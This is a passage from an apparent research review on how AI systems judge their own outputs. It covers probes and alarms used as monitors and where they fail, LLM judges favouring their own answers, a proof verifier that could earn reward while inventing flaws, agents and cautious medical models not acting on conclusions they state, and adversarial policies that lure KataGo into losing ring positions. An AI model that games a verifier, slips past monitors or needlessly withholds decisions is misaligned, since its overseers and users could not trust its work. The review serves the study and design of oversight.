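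Each method's score is the probability that it rates a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results for Mistral-7B-Instruct, with every method applied to the answer words.

| Method | Trivia | Gender-stereotype test | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score the generator gave to any part of the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is true | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
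| Probe | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

On the gender-stereotype test, the model's own verdict was worse than guessing, while the probe was right most of the time. The probe's advantage was smaller elsewhere. On trivia with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probe scored 0.83 and the best method based on the generator's output scored 0.79.

The probes didn't transfer well between tasks. Most did better than chance on other datasets, but they rarely beat the method based on the generator's output, which needs no training. When they did, the two tasks usually called on similar skills, such as answering different sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that these models have several separate signals of correctness rather than a universal one. A developer who wants to monitor a model with a probe would therefore need labelled mistakes from the same kind of task.

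A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones may only be detecting hard questions. To compare answers to the same question, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and picked the one the probe rated highest. This made little difference where the model was usually right. It raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, including those where the model mostly gave the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. Singling out these questions makes the gain look larger, since a majority vote fails on them by definition, but the probe still had to pick the right answer from many wrong ones.

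#### Knowledge that never reaches the output

Gekhman and colleagues designed their study around this comparison within a question. They asked three models roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On K, their pairwise ranking score, the probe beat every method based on the models' outputs in all 12 combinations of model and question type. It scored 40% higher on average than the best alternative, and the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

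One example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave these scores to some of the candidate answers:

| Answer | Probability of producing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
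| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |

Gemma strongly favours BMW when it generates an answer, but when it verifies the four answers, it approves them all and can't separate Volvo Buses from BMW Group. The probe ranks the two right answers highest but scores even the best one below 0.5, so a monitor that accepted only answers above 0.5 would have rejected all four.

Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues found that in 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it. This limits how much the probe can help in practice. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time, and using the probe to choose among 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer to the candidates wherever it was missing, the probe's choice was right 32.0% of the time.

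It is harder to say how much of this information the model could have used. The probe learned from labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions of the same types and the prompted verifier did not, so some of the gap between them may come from this training. A verifier fine-tuned on the same examples would be a fairer comparison.

### Training a model to assess its own proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained only to reach correct final answers often approve proofs with obvious flaws. When they asked their own proof generator to write and assess a proof in the same response, it also tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found the flaws. The generator starts training as a copy of the verifier, so a lack of skill at finding flaws probably doesn't fully explain this.

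The researchers first trained the verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors, or 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier could receive full reward for giving the right score even if it invented the flaws it reported, so the researchers trained a second checker to judge whether those flaws were real. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by this checker, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate.

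The generator then had to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. For a response in the right format, the reward was:

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score for it, and m is the quality of the written assessment. If m is 1, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
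| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator with a worthless proof earns more reward by rating it as worthless, and more still by fixing the proof before it finishes. But the reward formula doesn't train the generator to report its confidence. If a proof is either perfect or worthless, the generator maximises its expected reward by giving whichever rating is more likely to be correct, even if the odds are 51 to 49.

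After this training, the generator's self-assessments helped identify its better proofs. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the researchers ran 32 attempts per problem and let the generator revise each proof up to seven times. The proofs it rated highest scored well above the average attempt. The scores came from the researchers' verifier, which had also supplied the reward in training, so this test isn't fully independent.

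With a much larger search, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, as graded by human experts. On the problems it didn't fully solve, it typically identified the real flaws in its proofs. Training could therefore largely correct the habit of approving flawed proofs, at least in a field where a good verifier is available.

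### The reward implied by preference training

Some language models contain another evaluator that researchers can calculate without asking a question or training a probe. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses in which people, or another model, preferred one to the other. It starts from a reference model π_ref and produces a new policy π. The underlying theory assumes that π earns as much reward r as possible while paying a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from π_ref. The best policy under those terms is:

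π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward that the policy implies:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

*Reward Auditor* (2025) explains that Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. The remaining term, β log(π/π_ref), measures how much training raised or lowered the probability of a response. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes DPO as learning a reward model at its core.

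The implied reward can favour one response while the model keeps producing another. Suppose β is 0.1 and training changes the probabilities of two responses as follows:

| Response | Before training | After training | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The implied reward ranks B higher, but the model still produces A eight times as often. This can happen even when training meets its objective, because the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

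In practice, the final probabilities often don't match people's preferences. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) tested how often preference-tuned models give the preferred response in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the leading models did so less than 60% of the time on common datasets, when guessing would give 50%. The paper attributes this to the DPO objective, which is poorly suited to correcting even mild ranking errors in the reference model. In the example above, if people prefer B, training has moved both probabilities in the right direction without changing their order.

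A wrong ranking on a fixed dataset doesn't always affect what a model writes. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) points out that the model might rarely produce either of the responses being ranked, and that ranking accuracy has correlated little with how often people prefer the model's output. The 2024 paper found a strong correlation, but only while the model stayed close to its reference model.

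The implied reward also has limits as an evaluator. The formula is exact only if the policy can assign any probability to any response. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) notes that a real network can express only some of the possible reward functions. The calculation also needs the reference model. If it isn't available, *Reward Auditor* sets π_ref to 1, which makes the implied ranking identical to the generator's, so the two can't disagree. Because the training data records preferences, a high implied reward means a response resembles what people liked, which may not be correct.

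### Does a model favour its own text?

A model that approves its own wrong answer might be favouring its own text, or it might be unable to tell that the answer is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a control to separate these explanations. They took questions on which a judge's own answer was worse than another model's and measured how often the judge still voted for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model and measured the votes again. They counted only the extra votes for the judge's own answer as self-preference.

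| Judge and test | Votes for its own worse answer | Extra votes compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent bias, leaving 10.4% as possible self-preference. Most of the time, the judge was as likely to miss another model's mistake as its own. Individual results varied widely, and about half were still statistically significant. Larger models tended to show more self-preference, although some of those figures are based on few questions, such as 20 for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics. Asking the judge to reason first didn't reliably reduce the bias.

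*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, measures bias differently, by taking the average rank that outside judges give an answer and subtracting the rank given by the model that wrote it. If outside judges rank an answer third on average and its own model ranks it first, the bias is 2. This keeps a model from looking biased just because its answers deserve a high rank. But a model may miss a flaw in its answer for the same reason that it made the mistake, and that would count as self-preference under this measure. The control used by Roytburg and colleagues removes at least part of that effect.

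Switching judges helps only if the new judge is different enough. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies preference within model families, using judges that never score their own answers. In Nie and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's models overrated one another's answers as well as their own, Gemini favoured itself, and Claude overrated every model. The pipeline built on o3 removed most of this bias, including the preference for other OpenAI models.

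## Do language model agents act on what they know?

Language model agents don't reliably act on what they know. In several kinds of task, a model writes down or reports information that points to the right action and then takes a different one. It's hard to say how common this is, because the answer depends on what researchers count as evidence of knowledge. In the best-documented cases, the model first states a conclusion that its own premises don't support, then takes the action that matches that conclusion.

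### What counts as a knowing-doing gap?

An agent has a knowing-doing gap when it states or represents the right choice but makes a different one. Other failures can look the same from outside. Suppose an agent fails to book the flight a user needs. If nobody told it the date, it lacked information. If it chose the right flight but the booking site crashed, the execution failed. It has a knowing-doing gap only if it identified the right flight and then booked a different one. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which classifies agent failures, labels these cases "insufficient context", "execution failure" and "action mismatch".

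An agent can also act correctly after a wrong judgement. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) therefore takes the share of cases with a right judgement and a wrong action, and subtracts the share with a wrong judgement and a right action. On tasks that always require an external tool, the difference was 42.6 percentage points for one large Qwen3 model, mostly because the model failed to call tools it had judged necessary. For the version that reasons before acting, the difference was 2.0 points. A difference near zero doesn't mean that judgement and action agree, since it would also be zero if each kind of mismatch made up 20% of cases.

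### Bandit tasks

The best-known measurement comes from a bandit task, a standard test of learning by trial and error. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model, a set of coloured buttons whose random rewards have different averages. The agent gets 50 presses and has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying the others.

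The researchers told the model to use an algorithm called the upper confidence bound (UCB), which always picks the button with the highest score. A common form of the score is:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number for this button. The second term is larger for buttons with few presses, and an untried button has an infinite score. The model had to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores, and then choose.

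Schmied and colleagues counted the model as "knowing" if its calculations ranked the same button highest as the correct calculations did, so small arithmetic errors didn't matter. For "doing", they classified an action as optimal if it had the highest score, greedy if it had the highest score only among the buttons already tried, and "other" if it was neither.

Over 64 games, 87% of the model's calculations were correct. After a correct calculation, the model took the greedy action 58% of the time and the optimal one 21% of the time. These figures are uncertain because the paper also gives 89% for correct calculations and 64% for greedy actions. The 58% and 21% may also be shares of all decisions, which would make the shares after a correct calculation about 67% and 24%. Either way, greedy actions were nearly three times as common as optimal ones.

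Under these definitions, the greedy action and the optimal action are the same once the agent has tried every button. All the greedy actions in these figures must therefore come from turns when at least one button was still untried, which makes the failure narrower than it first appears. Finding the best choice on those turns takes no arithmetic, because any untried button has an infinite score, but the model kept returning to familiar buttons.

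In the researchers' sample response, the model had pressed buttons 11 times, always blue or green. It gave blue a score of 1.17, green 1.47, and every other button infinity. It then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed green. The action matched the model's stated conclusion, but that conclusion contradicted its scores. In a separate test, the researchers had agents try every button before choosing freely, and Gemma 2 27B then performed almost as well as the UCB algorithm.

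Smaller models may have less knowledge to act on. *PaperGuide* (2026) ran a similar test with three buttons on two 7-billion-parameter models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct identified the best button on only 13.7% of turns, and chose it on 41.6% of those. Picking at random would have given 33%. A version trained to read research papers did slightly better, identifying the best button on 16.5% of turns and choosing it on 50.3% of those. Both models failed more often at identifying the best button than at choosing it once they had identified it.

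Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to fine-tune the models on their own written reasoning, using the rewards from the buttons as feedback. The models' rewards came closer to what they would have earned by always pressing the best button. After 30,000 updates, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 12% more of the buttons. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. In tic-tac-toe, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, fine-tuning raised the small model's average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75.

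The paper concludes that fine-tuning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers measured the gap on the 27-billion-parameter model, but their fine-tuning results are for models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models explored more, as we'd expect if the gap had narrowed, but a model could also learn to try new buttons without getting any better at following its own calculations.

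### The belief-action gap

In the bandit task, the researchers could read the model's knowledge from its text. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates what an agent believes and values, then checks whether its actions fit those estimates. The agent is gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, which has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal in a 9×9 grid. It moves left, right, up or down and sees the whole grid as text at every step, so missing information can't explain its mistakes.

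The method has two parts. Probes on the model's activations estimate its belief, which is a probability for each possible state: where the agent is, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open. A value function g, which the researchers inferred from the agent's choices by inverse reinforcement learning, rates the state that each move leads to. Together they give the action regret, averaged over the states that the agent might believe it is in. The researchers call this average Δ and split it into two parts:

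Δ = R + I

R = maxₐ E[g(s′ₐ)] − E[g(s′_chosen)]

I = E[maxₐ g(s′ₐ)] − maxₐ E[g(s′ₐ)]

E is the average over the estimated belief, and s′ₐ is the state after move a. R is the belief-action gap, or how much worse the chosen move is than the best move given that belief. I is the value of perfect information, or how much the agent would gain by learning its true state before choosing.

For example, suppose an agent gives a 60% chance to being in cell 1 and 40% to cell 2, and rates its moves like this:

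| Move | Value if in cell 1 | Value if in cell 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Right | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Down | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Moving up averages 6 and moving down averages 2, so if the agent moves down, R is 6 − 2 = 4. An agent that knew its cell would move up in cell 1 and right in cell 2, for an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, so I is 8 − 6 = 2. The agent can avoid the loss of 4 by acting on its current belief, but it needs more information to avoid the loss of 2.

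Okcu and colleagues measured these quantities over 3,194 decisions. For the "before" figures, they made the model choose without reasoning. The held-out figures cover 762 decisions in states that were not in the probes' training data.

| Quantity | All, before reasoning | All, after | Held-out, before | Held-out, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
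| Value of perfect information I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

After reasoning, R fell by 43% overall and by 37% in the held-out states, so the agent's actions fitted its estimated beliefs and values better. But the estimated beliefs became less precise. In held-out states, the probe's best guess of the agent's position was within one cell of the truth 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after. The better fit therefore didn't come from a sharper estimate of position.

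The rise in I is harder to interpret. The agent is given the whole grid, so the uncertainty may be in the probe rather than the agent. When asked directly about neighbouring walls in 15 states, the model answered every question correctly, while probes on the original activations were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. The model may still have had information about position in a form that this probe couldn't decode.

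### How much of the gap is estimation error?

R depends on the value function, which predicted the agent's actions poorly. In states held out from its training, it predicted the agent's move 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after. Random guessing among the four available moves would be right 25% of the time. The 29.2% may be no better than always guessing the most common move, because the agent's choices without reasoning were heavily skewed towards some directions.

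The researchers fitted the values to the agent's own choices. If the values ranked every chosen move highest and the probes were certain of the true state, R would be zero. A positive R can therefore come from a poor fit, or from errors or uncertainty in the estimated belief. Where the fit is poor, the agent may have departed from stable values, or it may have followed values that a linear function of its activations couldn't capture. The fit improved after reasoning, which could explain some of the fall in R even if the agent used its beliefs no better than before.

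The size of the fall is also uncertain because Okcu and colleagues fitted separate functions before and after reasoning, and a unit of value may not mean the same thing in both. R still fell when they changed the softmax temperature, but that change adjusts both functions together and doesn't put them on a common scale.

One control suggests that the activations weren't the main obstacle. In a separate four-room grid, the researchers kept the activations and training procedure but replaced the agent's moves with the best possible ones. Accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations contain enough information to rank the moves almost perfectly. As with a probe, though, this doesn't show that the agent used that information. The agent's moves are also partly random because the researchers sampled them from the model's probabilities, so no value function could predict them all.

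The result is therefore good evidence that the agent's actions become more predictable from its internal states after it reasons, but much weaker evidence about how much the agent loses by ignoring its own beliefs.

### Where does the choice go wrong?

Okcu and colleagues also found failures that don't depend on the fitted values. In three decisions, the agent tried to walk into a wall, although the model correctly reported a wall in that direction when asked. These are the study's clearest cases of a gap between what the model reported and what the agent did, but they come from a small set chosen to examine failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. The researchers also asked about the wall in a separate query, which may have directed the model's attention to a wall it hadn't considered when it chose.

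The researchers tracked how the model's choice formed by cutting off its reasoning at many points and making it choose immediately. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, after changing six times on average. Only 14 of the 682 changes coincided with a change in whether the model correctly reported its surroundings.

In 161 cases, the model switched from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of these all six of its reports were correct. Not all of these 66 cases are failures to act on knowledge, because the reports covered only neighbouring walls, the key and the door, and a model could get them all right without knowing the shortest route. The reports helped a little in predicting such a switch within the next three sentences. Adding them raised average precision, a measure of how well a predictor ranks the true cases first, from 0.273 to 0.334. Random ranking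 would score 0.066.

The written reasoning strongly affected the model's choice. When the researchers took reasoning from one decision and placed it after the prompt for another, the model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to its original move. Adding one sentence that endorsed the model's second choice switched its decision in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed the decision in 9.6% of all cases. Editing the activations had much less effect, since pushing them towards a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push.

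*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found a similar pattern in poker-style decisions. The model had to estimate its chance of winning, state a rule, and apply it. Its action contradicted its stated conclusion in only 1.4% of 1,261 decisions. Its errors arose earlier:

- In 37.8% of errors, its estimate of the chance of winning was far off.
- In 33.4%, the estimate was plausible and the rule was correct, but the conclusion didn't follow from them.
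- The other 28.8% were borderline cases.

In most of the middle group's errors, the model was too cautious. It would get the numbers right, then describe its hand as weak or marginal and decide against its own rule. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. A monitor that only compared the conclusion with the action would miss them. It would also have to check whether the conclusion follows from the reasoning.

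### Separating knowledge from action in a longer task

In these short tasks, researchers can calculate the right action. Over months of simulated decisions, they often have only a total cost, which doesn't show whether the agent misread the situation or read it correctly and responded badly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) argues that the usual comparison with a reference policy doesn't separate these errors either. If the policy can see facts hidden from the agent, its advantage combines the value of those facts with the value of better decisions. In Okcu and colleagues' terms, the policy gains both R and I. *STOCKTAKE* therefore hides the same facts from its reference policy.

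In the test, an agent manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six hidden factors can cause trouble: demand, the supplier, freight prices, the port, product quality, and a canal on the shipping route. The agent sees only weekly symptoms, such as waiting times at the port. It can order by sea for about $4 a unit and wait three weeks, or pay $15 a unit for air freight that arrives the next week. Every unit of demand it can't meet costs $20. Each week, the agent has to explain its decision in writing before the next week begins.

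The reference policy receives the same weekly symptoms. It uses Bayes' rule to update a probability for each state of each factor, simulates about 200 possible futures, and takes the action with the lowest average cost. A much simpler policy ignores the symptoms and orders up to a fixed stock level. The agent's skill score is:

skill = (cost of simple policy − cost of agent) / (cost of simple policy − cost of reference)

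In one episode, the simple policy, which ignored the symptoms, cost $9,101 and the reference cost $6,932. Claude Sonnet 5 cost $8,539, which gave it a skill score of 0.26. A negative score means the agent did worse than the simple policy.

Each model played 50 episodes. Another language model read the written explanations and recorded which problems the agent had named. The last two columns show how often the agent ran out of stock in weeks with a real problem, depending on whether it had named that problem.

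| Model | Problems detected | Average skill | Out of stock, problem named | Out of stock, problem not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

The models detected problems at similar rates, usually within a week, but their costs differed widely. The two with negative skill detected problems slightly faster than the other two. DeepSeek's average skill is somewhat misleading, because its median was 0.15 and it beat the simple policy in 28 of the 50 episodes, but differences in detecting problems still can't explain the spread in skill.

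Deb and Krishnan's knowing-doing rate is the share of correctly diagnosed weeks that end without enough stock. In episodes with long port congestion and rising demand, it was between 34% and 43%. But the rate is a poor measure of failure to act. The best and worst models in the table both have a rate of 26%, and all four models ran out of stock more often when they had named the problem than when they hadn't. The researchers attribute this to the worst weeks being both the easiest to notice and the hardest to get through without running out. A shortage may also result from an order placed weeks earlier.

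An agent can also respond badly without running out of stock. In one episode, DeepSeek correctly identified a two-week canal closure, then locked in freight prices for four weeks, paid for air freight, and ordered 80 units when it already had 117 on the way and weekly demand was about 20. It still had to pay the fees and the cost of holding the extra stock after the canal reopened, and its skill for the episode was −1.45.

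Some of these failures may still be failures of knowledge. In another episode, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised that the port was congested and skipped its sea order. Six weeks later, with no stock left, it again ordered nothing because 104 units were already on the way, although they were stuck behind the same congestion. It had misjudged the consequences of a problem it had correctly identified. The agents and the reference policy get the same symptoms but may not draw equally good inferences from them. The reference policy also has the exact probabilities that govern the simulation, while the agents get only a description in words. A low skill score can therefore reflect poor forecasts as well as poor decisions, even when the agent names the right problem.

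### Reluctance to commit

In medical decisions, a model might have a good reason not to act on a correct idea. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models on 2,005 cancer-care decisions, 1,586 from US treatment guidelines and 419 from published cases of colorectal cancer. A program compared each answer with a reference answer and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the correct next step.

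In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct step but the final decision didn't reflect it. Even for Qwen 3.6-Plus, which had the highest rate, these cases made up only about one in eight of the answers that weren't fully correct.

The gap was largest in cautious models. They often listed the right treatment among several options and then asked for more information, or presented the options without choosing one. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, at 3.1%, but also the lowest score on the guideline questions. It and GPT-5.5, the two most decisive models, acted too early or without enough information on about 21% of those questions, compared with 4% to 8% for the other seven. A smaller gap can therefore mean that a model commits more readily, including to wrong and unsafe decisions.

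Zhang and colleagues describe the gap as a failure of decision and not of knowledge, but a model can mention the right treatment without knowing that it is right. A model that lists three treatments and can't choose between them would still count as having the knowledge. It's also unclear how often the caution was a mistake. The researchers report that models often asked for more information when a guideline allowed several treatments, but they also include such questions in the 84% of guideline items where asking first is correct. Two oncologists agreed with 93.1% of the program's verdicts that they reviewed, but those verdicts were about the answers, not about whether mentioning a treatment in the reasoning showed knowledge.

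## How well does disagreement flag ordinary failures?

Disagreement between a network's evaluator and its policy can reveal some ordinary mistakes, but it misses those that both make. If failures are rare, most of the alarms may be false. Robotics researchers have had more success with a related signal, a running estimate of whether the current attempt will succeed, although training it requires labelled failures.

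### Sensitivity, false alarms and precision

The sensitivity of an alarm is the share of failures that set it off. Its false-alarm rate is the share of sound decisions that set it off, and its precision is the share of alarms that point to failures. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and 5% of them are failures. The alarm goes off on 97% of the failures and 10% of the sound decisions.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
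|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 485 | 15 | 500 |
| Sound decisions | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |

Only 485 of the 1,435 alarms are real, so the precision is about 34%. In general, if f is the failure rate, s the sensitivity and a the false-alarm rate:

precision = f·s / (f·s + (1 − f)·a)

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise the precision to 84%. The strong Leela network's policy went wrong in endgames 0.23% of the time, and at that failure rate the original alarm's precision would be about 2%.

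The 97% in this example matches the figure for Leela's forgotten puzzles, but the 10% is invented, because those puzzles are all failures and can't be used to measure false alarms. A check that flagged every move would score 100% on them. To find the false-alarm rate, researchers would have to run the same check on positions where the network chooses well, in the proportions that occur in real play.

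False alarms also add up over a long task. If each sound decision has an independent 10% chance of causing a false alarm, 99.5% of flawless 50-step runs will include at least one.

Many studies report only the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success (0.5 for guessing). The AUC doesn't depend on how common failures are, so when they are rare, most of an alarm's warnings can be false even if its AUC is high.

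### When the evaluator makes the same mistake

The best-known shared errors come from attacks on KataGo, a very strong open-source Go program based on AlphaZero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained an attacker on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of connected stones and then capture it. The attacker is otherwise weak enough to lose to amateurs.

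| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's value head predicted a KataGo win with more than 99% confidence. The prediction often collapsed only one move before the capture. If the value head rates the chosen move above 99%, no other move can be rated more than one percentage point higher, so the action regret is almost zero, which is too small to trigger the alarm.

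The attacker's value network made predictions that were less confident than the victim's and changed more slowly. It had been trained on games in which the ring attack worked, so an evaluator trained on different games from the victim's might have given some warning. A second engine trained in the usual way would be a poorer check, because people have used the same attack by hand to beat several other strong Go programs.

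Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had started some training games from ring positions. The researchers themselves ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other. They also trained a new Go program on a transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's. They then trained new attackers against each defence:

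| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Luring KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
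| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against the attacks used in training but not against new variations, even though people find these easy to handle. The transformer result rules out KataGo's type of network as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues think the likely cause is self-play, in which a program plays only opponents with the same blind spots.

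In the fourth game of their 2016 match, Lee Sedol exposed a delay in the evaluations of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said at the time that AlphaGo went wrong at move 79, when its value network gave it about a 70% chance of winning. The estimate didn't plunge until around move 87, four of AlphaGo's own moves later. The estimate at move 79 therefore gave no warning, though it doesn't show whether the value network rated a different move higher.

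In some chess puzzles, the evaluator misjudges every move. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) tested a quickly trained version of AlphaZero on 53 positions chosen to confuse chess engines. It solved 3.64% of them, even with a million simulations per position. In one position, White can draw by moving the king to a neighbouring white square, and every other move loses. The policy treated the moves as equally good, and the value head predicted a win after all of them. Search then changed the prediction to a loss, which was also wrong for the drawing moves.

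The network could learn these positions. When the researchers started some of its training games from the puzzles, without giving it the solutions, it solved 96.23%. But it solved only 11.76% when trained on one family of puzzles and tested on another. As in Go, the errors were in positions unlike those in training, where a warning would be most useful.

Separate models can share errors too. *Wrong Together* (2026) uses groups of language models to simulate how people respond. For estimates of differences between responses, disagreement among the models predicted errors with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the entropy (spread) of their combined answers. But when humans took over the 20% of cases with the most disagreement, the share of invalid results among the rest fell only from 63.7% to 54.8%. Most of the errors were in cases where the models largely agreed.

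An alarm can also stop working when the policy improves. In one test in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026), a good answer had to be feasible and meet a second condition, but the evaluator judged only feasibility. Training raised the share of feasible answers from 26% to 87%. After that, the evaluator had never learned to detect most of the remaining failures, and its AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.51. Developers therefore have to retest an alarm after each round of training.

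### Picking the highest rating picks errors

An evaluator can also cause false alarms through maximisation bias, because its highest rating often goes to a rarely tried action that it overrates.

These errors can spread during training. Many critics learn Q(s,a) from the target r + γ · maxQ(s′,a′), where the maximum is over the actions in the next state. If the critic overrates one of those actions, the target is too high, and so is the rating of the action that led there. The usual remedy is to train two critics and use the lower rating. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how the algorithm TD3 does this. Leaving out some small random noise that TD3 adds to the next action, the target is:

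y = r + γ · min(Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′))

Here a′ is the actor's action in the next state. The two critics start from different random weights, so if one overrates an action by chance, the other may rate it more accurately.

To see how much this can help, suppose 30 actions are equally good and each critic's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the two critics' errors are independent, the average error in the selected action's rating is:

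| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| One critic selects the action and rates it | +2.0 |
| The lower of two ratings selects the action and rates it | +1.1 |
| One critic selects the action and the other rates it | 0 |

If the critics make identical errors, all three methods give +2.0. Real pairs fall in between because they usually learn from the same data.

Twin critics don't always prevent a collapse. In *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (2026), a policy that copied a successful teacher started with a 100% cure rate in a simulated tumour treatment. Further training with TD3, which uses twin critics, reduced the rate to 0% within 1,000 steps in a test with 30 random seeds. The paper attributes the collapse of such methods to the critic.

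Researchers can also use an ensemble of critics and treat the spread of their ratings as a warning. *BCPPO* (2026) tested this on 223,607 steps from trained agents. The researchers added random noise to the agents' actions and checked whether the critics disagreed more about the altered actions. The AUC was 0.568, barely better than guessing. The spread did flag some risky decisions, but the researchers conclude that it isn't a generally reliable guide to prediction error or safety.

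Other approaches limit what the critic can choose or give it better examples. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), the critic ranks only treatments from a proposal based on clinicians' decisions, because the medical records contain outcomes only for treatments patients received. The paper also reports the gap between the critic's two outputs, but cautions that this gap is not a probability that the treatment is safe.

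Robot critics need training on failures as well as successes. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026), critics fine-tuned only on successful attempts were 26% less accurate at telling successes from failures. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) measures a similar weakness, which it calls value optimism, as the share of failing action sequences that a model rates above 0.5. Developers with a set of confirmed failures can measure this share before using a critic as an alarm.

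### Detecting failures while a robot works

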